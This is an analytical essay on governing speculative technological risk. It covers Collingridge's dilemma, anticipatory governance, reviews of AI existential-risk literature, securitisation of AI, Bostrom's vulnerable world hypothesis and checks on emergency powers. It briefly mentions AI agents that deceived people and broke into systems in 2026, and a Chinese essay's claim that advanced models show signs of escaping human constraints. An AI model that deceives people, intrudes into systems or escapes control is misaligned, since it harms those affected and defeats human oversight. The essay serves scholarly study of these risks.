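In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why waiting for better knowledge can make a technology harder to control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy and daily life depend on it so heavily that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1905, for example, a city could easily have restricted private cars, but hardly anyone foresaw what they would do to towns and the air. By 1970 the effects were obvious, and millions of people lived in places they could not leave without a car.

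Engineers can sometimes act early without knowing which harm will occur. Suppose they can list ten ways in which a new device might cause harm, only one of which will prove real. Designing out each problem now would cost $1 million, while correcting the real one after millions of people had bought the device would cost $1 billion. Making all ten changes now would cost $10 million, a hundredth of the cost of the later correction. This works only if the real harm is on the list and the changes do not cause new problems.

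Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people could correct cheaply if they turned out badly. His reasoning favours, for example, many small power stations over a few huge ones that take decades to build and pay for. It resembles the economists' argument for keeping options open.

### Governing without a forecast

The American political scientist David Guston has developed a broader response called anticipatory governance. He describes it in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) as society's capacity to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". It combines public engagement, foresight based on scenarios rather than predictions, and integration, which brings social scientists and ethicists into contact with researchers during their work. For example, an ethicist visiting a laboratory might ask a chemist why she uses a toxic solvent, and the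 chemist might replace it before a factory is built to use it.

Nordmann replied in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* that people can prepare without trying to know the future. He describes physics students who had to drop a ball onto a marked spot while running across a basketball court. They knew the law of inertia, but many let go directly above the spot, so the ball carried on past it. Basketball players do better without thinking about the law. He also argues that fracking, an old method of extracting gas and oil, surprised policymakers because they paid too much attention to the future and expected new science to transform energy supply.

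He wants people to train for accidents that can happen in the world as they know it, as firefighters and pilots do. He thinks people who try to find the right moment to steer a technology, as Collingridge's dilemma seems to require, overestimate how much anyone can control history. Guston considers the charge of hubris in his article and accepts that anticipatory governance may not be a complete solution. Elsewhere he has compared ethicists who look only at the present to ostriches.

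The two positions are closer than they seem, because Nordmann's own examples include a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant. He counts this as part of the known world because "versions of these events have happened before". But people can disagree about what counts as a version. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers resembles a human hacker, so a security team can train for it. An AI system that permanently takes control from humanity has no close precedent, and training for familiar accidents would probably not be enough to prepare for it.

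There is still little evidence on how well anticipatory governance works as a whole. In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) propose it for AI in nuclear power, with an international observatory to track how the industry uses AI. They have a good reason to start early, since engineers chose the height of Fukushima's sea wall and the position of its emergency generators before construction began, decades before the accident. But they report that earlier applications to technologies such as self-driving cars were mostly one-off exercises in public participation and did not create a full system of governance.

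### Eighty-one papers on AI and existential risk

The argument about nanotechnology has returned with AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI to identify their assumptions, and cited Nordmann's criticism of "if and then" reasoning. They searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, on 27 September 2024 and found 233 records. After removing 45 duplicates, they screened the remaining 188 by title and abstract, kept 110 for closer reading, and then dropped 29 of those. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81 papers.

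| Subject | What they found | What they want readers to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of AI | Frequent comparisons with humans, and many definitions that rely on consciousness, sentience or autonomy | Does the author switch from AI to AGI, and on what grounds? |
| Dates and probabilities | Widespread numerical estimates, and some predictions of a sudden loss of control | Does the author treat the risk as something people can calculate? |
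| Social conditions | Almost no discussion of infrastructure, money, ownership or politics | Does the argument include the economic, material and political conditions that AI depends on? |

One paper in the sample put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5 per cent, while another suggested that AI agents based on language models could cut the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look objective. They want researchers and officials to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how AI is built, owned and used now, since any future AI will develop from those conditions.

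Their criticism of the definitions is useful, but it affects fewer arguments than they imply. An AI system does not have to be conscious to break into a power company's network, so anyone worried about such an attack can leave consciousness out of the argument. The missing social conditions are a more serious fault, because the supply of chips or a government's intervention could stop the predicted events.

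Bareis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" (problems that would be nice to have) than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. A danger can be plausible even if many papers argue for it badly. Bareis and colleagues also rarely say how many of the 81 papers made each mistake, so readers cannot tell how common the mistakes are.

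The sample is also limited to work in English that the two databases had indexed by September 2024. This leaves out AI companies' technical reports and most preprints (papers posted online before peer review), where much of the experimental research on whether AI systems deceive people or resist control appears. The search terms favoured papers that use phrases such as "existential risk", so the review could miss work on the same dangers under other names. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases do not cover every view, and suspect that critics of the idea publish elsewhere.

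Some later work does consider society. *AI 2027* builds its plot around competition between companies and governments. Other work describes a gradual loss of human control through changes in the economy, culture and politics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, welcomes these accounts but objects that they let society slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He compares the fear of AI to a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect superintelligence could cause serious conflict before it arrives. Adding opposition would make a smooth slide into disaster less likely, but it could introduce new dangers.

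### Checking the sceptics against late 2026

Bareis and colleagues rely on several sceptical claims about AI itself. They cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that slowing improvement in computer chips and falling research productivity made runaway growth in machine intelligence unlikely. They also repeat the criticism that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, are too narrow to show general ability.

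Slower chips now look like a weaker obstacle. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in AI capabilities, although computing power remained perhaps the most important resource for research. Ho and colleagues had estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers could match a given result with a thirty-sixth of the computation after two years, even if chips did not improve.

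AI may also counteract the decline in research productivity. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Eight tasks cannot show that progress will keep accelerating. Thorstad's argument against growth that continues until machines surpass people as far as people surpass mice may still be right, but it is a poor reason to expect AI progress to stall soon.

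The complaint about benchmarks is also weaker now that AI systems have solved mathematical problems whose answers nobody knew. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, so success there may not carry over to messier work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in a 2026 study of programmers that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. This supports the sceptics' point that organisations limit how quickly better AI changes the world.

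The deceptions and break-ins by AI agents in 2026 showed that loss of control over particular systems is no longer purely hypothetical either. These incidents were far less serious than human extinction, but they are the kind of present evidence that Nordmann asked for, and they make it harder to dismiss the whole subject as speculation.

### Lazar's technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar defends thinking ahead in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University. He calls it anticipatory ethics and thinks it is most useful under four conditions:

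- The technology is advancing quickly.
- A research discovery could soon reach the whole of society.
- The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
- People can influence the outcome in advance.

Lazar thinks AI meets all four conditions, though he accepts that the second is contentious. Companies can send a new model to billions of people in a software update, but they may need years to reorganise their work around it. The fourth condition helps explain why Nordmann's criticism applies better to nanotechnology than to AI. In Lazar's view, ethicists could advise on whether nanotechnology research should go ahead but had little say in its design, whereas AI developers can decide how their systems behave.

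Lazar recommends limiting speculation to a "technological horizon", the set of futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present AI and institutions. Within it, ethicists take a plausible extension of an existing system, place it in roughly today's society, and look for features that would make particular harms or benefits more likely, without trying to predict how the world will turn out. For instance, if a few large companies control the platforms on which AI agents work, better agents could concentrate power further. Designers and regulators can work on that risk even if nobody knows how good the agents will become.

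Lazar cites research on biased algorithms as a success. Researchers showed early on that machine-learning systems could discriminate against disadvantaged groups, and he thinks the harm has been smaller than feared because people acted on their warnings. He may be right, but the outcome alone is not enough to establish this, as with fears about the Y2K computer bug. A better test would compare organisations that adopted the recommended checks with similar ones that did not.

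He then argues that transformative AI, which would rapidly change nearly every part of society, lies inside the horizon. He thinks it could well arrive within a decade, built by today's leading companies from systems similar to today's, in a world that still looks broadly familiar. This is in some tension with his definition of transformative AI, which includes having capabilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. Holding institutions fixed is also difficult when studying a technology that changes all of them.

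His answer is more convincing if transformative AI comes soon. A system built in 2028 will probably resemble those of 2026 and enter a similar society, while one built in 2070 may do neither. Early arrival would therefore make advance work more urgent and more feasible. But a sudden breakthrough based on a quite different design could also come soon and make much of that work useless.

Lazar suggests starting with what AI companies say they want to build. A company that promises a safe superintelligence, for example, should be able to explain how a democratic public would keep control of it. Asking for that explanation requires no forecast, so even Nordmann could accept it. A more ambitious approach is to look for assumptions in political theory that would fail. Theories of equality assume that people have roughly similar abilities and depend on one another, but a software agent could copy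 itself or merge with another.

### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Critics often say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial urging people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Lazar replies that whether one concern crowds out another is an empirical question. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the critics' claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

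Three online survey experiments in 2024 involved 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some people read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

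The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in an earlier study | Change in the third study |
|---|---|---|
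| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, and at the usual threshold three or four of those would look significant by chance. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction in the table, narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in the larger third study, where people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

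This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public forget about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, but it is weaker evidence about legislators, journalists and research funders. Participants could rate both dangers highly, while a committee with time for one hearing has to choose. The surveys also measured reactions to one set of headlines, not to years of coverage. Researchers could test the stronger claim by checking whether hearings and grants on present harms fall when those on extinction rise.

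Warnings of extinction may have the opposite weakness of not holding people's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Some of the team work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, which gives them an interest in finding messages that work but no obvious reason to understate the effect of extinction warnings.

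## Who gains authority from a possible catastrophe

People who warn of a catastrophe usually also say who should have the power to prevent it. Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), explains how they persuade others to grant that power. They "securitise" an issue by presenting it as a threat to survival, so that people accept measures they would otherwise reject.

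### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

In securitisation, a speaker, such as a minister, claims that the survival of something people value, usually the state, is under threat. The speaker then asks an audience, such as parliament, to accept an exceptional measure, such as detention without trial. If the audience agrees, the issue leaves ordinary politics, where opponents bargain over costs. According to a 1998 book quoted in E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, securitisation "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

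The audience can refuse, or different audiences can disagree. The Bush administration won over Congress on Iraq but not the United Nations Security Council.

In this theory, a government can securitise a real danger, and may be right to. But Wæver thinks societies usually do better with "less security, more politics", as the political scientist Vuori explains in *Chinese Macrosecuritization*. Wæver compares securitisation to raising a bet, because a government that has called something a matter of survival has much more to lose if it fails to deal with it.

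### When the threatened object is humanity

In 2009 Buzan and Wæver introduced the term "macrosecuritisation" for claims about threats to something larger than a nation, such as humanity. These claims work differently from claims about national threats, partly because nobody has the authority to grant emergency powers on humanity's behalf. Vuori points out that many countries have laws that give officials extra powers in a national emergency, while an international declaration of a climate emergency mostly recognises a danger. It is also harder to see what the speaker stands to gain. A general who asks for money to defend the country would obviously benefit from getting it, but someone who speaks for humanity may seem to have no personal interest.

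If the event has never occurred, the audience has no past cases to compare with the claim. There is also no obvious moment when the emergency ends. Wars end, but people will always be able to imagine an engineered pandemic, so a government that justifies a power by that possibility can use the same justification indefinitely.

Attempts to securitise global dangers have mostly failed so far. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) studied the 1940s talks on international control of atomic energy and the talks on climate cooperation from 1987 to 1992. They argue that treating these dangers as threats to humanity's survival challenged the system of sovereign states, so policymakers came to see both dangers as ones humanity could live with indefinitely.

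The nuclear threat produced no world authority, but it did give national governments more power. Cremer and Kemp (2021) note in *Democratising Risk* that it led the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, to give the president alone the ability to launch a nuclear attack and to keep far more military information secret.

### Sears, Hobson and existential security

In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) argued that policymakers should make humanity's survival a goal of security policy. He argued that people face a growing range of threats of their own making, and that pursuing national security could make some of them worse. In an arms race, for example, each state may feel safer with more weapons while the danger to everyone grows. Under his alternative, existential security, states and global institutions would protect humanity through mutual restraint and resilience, and plan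 across generations.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcome Sears's attempt to say what security means in this setting, but ask whose power it would extend. They point out that people have often used "humanity" in ways that left some humans out, and that talk of a single threatened species hides differences between those who create the dangers and those most exposed to them. They also object to treating risks like threats. A threat is direct and close, such as an army at the border, while a risk lies in conditions that might lead to harm later. If risks also justify emergency measures, almost any activity could become a security matter. They fear that existential security would become "the practices of a global security elite", working within the existing hierarchy of states.

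The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty illustrates Hobson and Corry's objection. It recognises five states as nuclear powers and requires the other members to do without nuclear weapons. The treaty has probably made everyone safer by limiting the spread of the bomb, but it has also preserved the five states' advantage. The objection is much weaker against a treaty that binds every member equally, such as the ban on biological weapons. Sears's proposal included mutual restraint of this kind.

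Powerful states would still have to agree. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Sears later concluded that earlier attempts to securitise dangers to humanity had failed mainly because of rivalry between great powers. Lewis-Jones (2025) applies the idea to nuclear weapons in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security* and argues that it can succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national interest. He is probably right, but this leaves the decisions with the governments whose motives Hobson and Corry distrust.

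### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the hardest case for anyone who distrusts emergency powers. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks readers to imagine that physicists had discovered an easy way to cause a nuclear explosion with common materials. The argument for near-total surveillance then runs as follows:

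1. If people keep inventing things, someone may discover a cheap and easy way to destroy civilisation.
2. Among billions of people, at least a few would use it.
3. Punishment afterwards would be useless, so the authorities would have to stop every attempt.
4. Governments cannot reliably prevent the discovery, keep it secret, or make everyone peaceful.
5. Only constant monitoring of nearly everyone, with police ready to intervene, would stop every attempt.

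Bostrom describes one possible system, in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and "freedom officers" would watch the output and send police or drones when they saw something suspicious. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Cremer and Kemp respond to those who call the paper a mere thought experiment by pointing out that it appeared in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and that Bostrom promoted it in a TED talk.

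If all five premises were true, most people would probably accept the tags, since the alternative is death. But the system would have to stop almost every attempt. Suppose 10 million people could build the weapon and each had a one in 10 million chance of trying in any year, which would mean about one attempt a year. If the system stopped 99 per cent of attempts, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeded within a century. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the system would have to stop 99.99 per cent of attempts.

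Cremer and Kemp say there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. This is only a weak reason to doubt that the tags would work, because American agencies have never tried anything as intrusive. A better objection is that an autocrat could take over the system, and the resulting regime might be permanent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a black ball this century, and the system would prevent the disaster in nine cases out of ten. It would then reduce the risk by nine percentage points. If it had more than a 9 per cent chance of leading to a permanent tyranny that people thought as bad as the disaster, it would do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate either figure well, and as with research on dangerous viruses, large stakes alone aren't enough to decide whether to act.

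Bostrom accepts that surveillance is dangerous, but notes that in some scenarios the surveillance system would have to be in place before the destructive technology is discovered. As a guide to policy, the argument is weakest here, because people would have to accept a definite loss of privacy and a real risk of tyranny to guard against an invention that may not be possible.

The fourth premise is also doubtful. Cremer and Kemp cite the 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed such research. Bostrom replies that giving up technological development in general is hardly realistic and would be extremely costly. He has a good point about a general halt, but governments can restrict one dangerous line of research, or monitor a few critical materials rather than the whole population. For example, companies that make DNA can check orders for sequences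 from dangerous viruses. These checks would not help if the weapon needed only sand and a battery, but they could greatly reduce the danger from engineered viruses, and few people would notice them.

Monitoring citizens also does little about dangers that governments create. Cremer and Kemp observe that military industries, large technology firms and powerful states are the main producers of the worst hazards, and would also control the surveillance. One of Bostrom's categories is a weapon that lets a state strike first and destroy its rivals safely. He proposes stronger global governance for such cases, which again raises Hobson and Corry's question of who would run it.

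### The charge against existential risk studies

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at two of the leading centres for existential risk research, in Oxford and Cambridge, when they wrote *Democratising Risk*. They argue that the field rests on a "techno-utopian approach", which holds that future beings with enhanced minds and bodies could live much better lives than ours, that the best future contains the greatest total happiness, and that bringing it about matters more than most present concerns.

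Cremer and Kemp think few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey they cite, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes the second belief. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, who tend to hold the first belief, 90 per cent were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that unpopular beliefs can be true, but they object to building these beliefs into the definition of the risk. On Bostrom's definition, a fair and peaceful society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

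Cremer and Kemp think existential risk studies could recommend harmful responses. If trillions of future lives are at stake, almost any sacrifice by living people can look worthwhile. Governments already tend to use emergencies to gain power, which Cremer and Kemp call the "stomp reflex". They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the disaster. The study can't fully separate the effect of emergency powers from the effect of the kind of government that uses them, but it doesn't support the idea that these powers save lives.

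Davidson's *Extinctiopolitics* (2022) argues that the image of human extinction hides the social causes of present disasters such as the climate crisis. Bareis and colleagues make the same complaint about papers on AI.

Defenders can reply that concern about extinction does not depend on techno-utopian values. In a 2023 paper, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives of people alive today, already justifies much more American spending on preventing catastrophes. For example, cutting the risk of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 330,000 American lives in expectation. They also proposed that advocates of future generations should accept such analysis as the basis for government policy. This proposal answers much of the worry about sacrificing the living.

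Others in the field have accepted part of the charge. In *From distant catastrophe to present action* (2026), the Cambridge researchers Bland, Sundaram and Avin acknowledged the criticism that the field focuses too much on a few futures that elites favour and relies on ethical assumptions most people don't share. They invited other researchers to a workshop to try out exercises meant to include a wider range of people and concerns.

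One of Cremer and Kemp's examples is now dated. They complained in 2021 that the philosopher Toby Ord recommended research on making advanced AI safe instead of delaying or stopping its development. Ferguson (2026) reports in *AIpocalypse Now* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for companies to improve AI more slowly. The AI Futures Project has since urged a pause. But Cremer and Kemp's main point still holds. People who agree that extinction would be terrible can disagree about which other futures to avoid and what to give up to avoid them, and a small group of researchers has no special right to decide that for everyone.

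### Twenty-five American statements about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined how American institutions present AI as a security issue. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

Some texts on AI use the language of threats, naming an enemy and calling for urgent, exceptional action. Others use the language of risk, describing harms that might arise from many causes and calling for precautions and routine regulation. The contrast is clearest between a 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentions China 696 times, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

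| Share of all coded passages in the text | Biden's executive order | Commission report |
|---|---|---|
| Militarisation | 1.60% | 10.67% |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |

Scientific organisations more often spoke of a danger to all humanity. Some described it as a risk, while the Center for AI Safety compared AI to nuclear war in a one-sentence statement in 2023. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner instead wanted to protect the "free world", mainly from China.

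Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a body's mandate shapes how it talks about AI. This is plausible, but the commission also reported under President Trump, and they accept that the administration may explain some of the difference. They selected government texts that already discussed security or risk, so the study can't show how common such language is. They may be right that the language of risk leads to more lasting and cooperative policy, but the study didn't test this, because it measured only what speakers said, not whether audiences agreed or what governments then did.

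Their most useful argument is that measures taken for national security can benefit everyone. If the United States makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, it also keeps those models from terrorists. They add that states gave up biological weapons programmes for their own security before they negotiated a ban. But concern for national security can speed up a dangerous race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

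### Three rival futures

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the futures that three camps in the AI debate promote, using one text from each: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms. For each text, it examines the future described, the place of different social groups, the role of science, and how much people can still change.

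| Text | Main danger | Who should have authority |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Superintelligent AI kills everyone | Governments acting together, with a global "off switch" |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Regulation and stagnation | Entrepreneurs and markets |
| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | AI deepens existing inequality | Affected communities, which may refuse a technology |

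Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each of the three camps treats the future as largely fixed unless people adopt its remedy. They think this leaves too little room for policies that officials adjust as evidence comes in.

MIRI and DAIR are not fatalists, because both ask people to change what would otherwise happen, and DAIR explicitly rejects the idea that technology follows a set path. A fairer criticism is that each camp presents its own remedy as the only one. Oldenburg and Papyshev examine only one text per camp, and they acknowledge that they did not trace how these ideas reach policymakers. Their comparison still shows that each camp would give authority to a different group, and that each describes the danger in a way that makes its choice look natural.

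### A warning from Beijing

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde developed their theory in Europe, and most later studies deal with democracies. An essay published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, offers a small test of how well the theory works elsewhere. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival.

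*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called the language on existential risk in a journal essay the strongest in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Two months before the essay, Beijing had dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering" (The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026). The essay may express only the journal's view, and it doesn't call for AI development to slow down.

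Like a securitising speaker, 青原 claims that humanity's survival is under threat, but mostly asks for ordinary measures. These include risk monitoring, early warning, firm safety limits, and international cooperation that begins with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. 青原 also accuses "individual countries" of stretching the idea of security to justify export controls on AI. Western scholars give a similar warning about securitisation, but this essay appears in the official journal of a one-party state and directs the warning at a rival.

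Vuori found a similar pattern in China's earlier policy. Chinese leaders opposed nuclear weapons without presenting them as a threat to humanity, and treated climate change mainly as a matter of international politics. After September 2001, however, they joined the global war on terror, used it to recast unrest in Xinjiang as terrorism, and eventually built internment camps there. An authoritarian government can therefore securitise an issue when it wants to.

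Claims of an existential threat serve different purposes in the United States and China. An American president may need to persuade Congress to grant a power, while China's leaders already have most of the powers they might want at home. The essay was probably meant more for officials and foreign governments. Securitisation theory can describe this, but only if scholars stop assuming that a speaker who claims an existential threat must be asking for permission to break the rules. We cannot tell from one essay how widely this applies.

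The essay gives a large role to the United Nations and to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which was founded in Shanghai in 2026 and which the essay describes as a major Chinese initiative. Hobson and Corry would recognise this combination of concern for humanity's survival and a great power's influence. Cooperation can still be worthwhile. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though neither government gave much detail.

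### Limits on emergency power

An expiry date forces a government to ask again for a power it gained in a crisis. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Expiry dates worked better in Britain's Coronavirus Act. Most of its temporary powers expired on schedule in March 2022, although members of Parliament never used their six-monthly votes to end them early. By then the worst of the pandemic was over, whereas nobody could say that the danger of terrorism had passed. Expiry dates are therefore likely to be least effective at ending powers justified by dangers that remain merely possible. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would help, as with asset freezes.

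Independent review has worked at least once. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American government watchdog with access to secret files, examined the bulk collection of telephone records. It found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the programme the next year. But the review began only after Edward Snowden had leaked the programme's existence, and the board is not very independent, because the president can dismiss its members. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Democratic members, which left the board without a quorum. According to Ferguson, Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. Much would depend on who appoints them and whether they may publish their findings.

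Publishing the assumptions behind a warning lets outsiders check it before they grant powers in response. Epidemiologists could challenge Dark Winter's infection rate because its designers had stated it. *AI 2027* included dates, so its writers could grade their own forecasts. Neither case shows that publication changes policy, and the smallpox campaign went ahead anyway. A weakness of Jen Easterly's proposed AI council is that its weekly assessments would be classified, so outsiders could not check them.

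Cremer and Kemp put most of their hope in democracy. They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to consider proposals for reducing existential risk, and expect them to reject extreme measures. Citizens' assemblies have already been tried on other subjects. In 2017, an Irish assembly recommended liberalising abortion law, and the next year 66 per cent of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban. A French assembly of 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change, but the government weakened or dropped many of them. In 2021, the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. An assembly seems to have the most influence when politicians commit beforehand to a vote on its advice.

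Democracy doesn't always restrain frightened people. The United States Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1. An assembly that heard evidence for several months would probably be calmer, but it couldn't meet in time once an emergency had begun. It would be more useful beforehand, to decide which powers a government may use in a pandemic or an AI crisis, and for how long.
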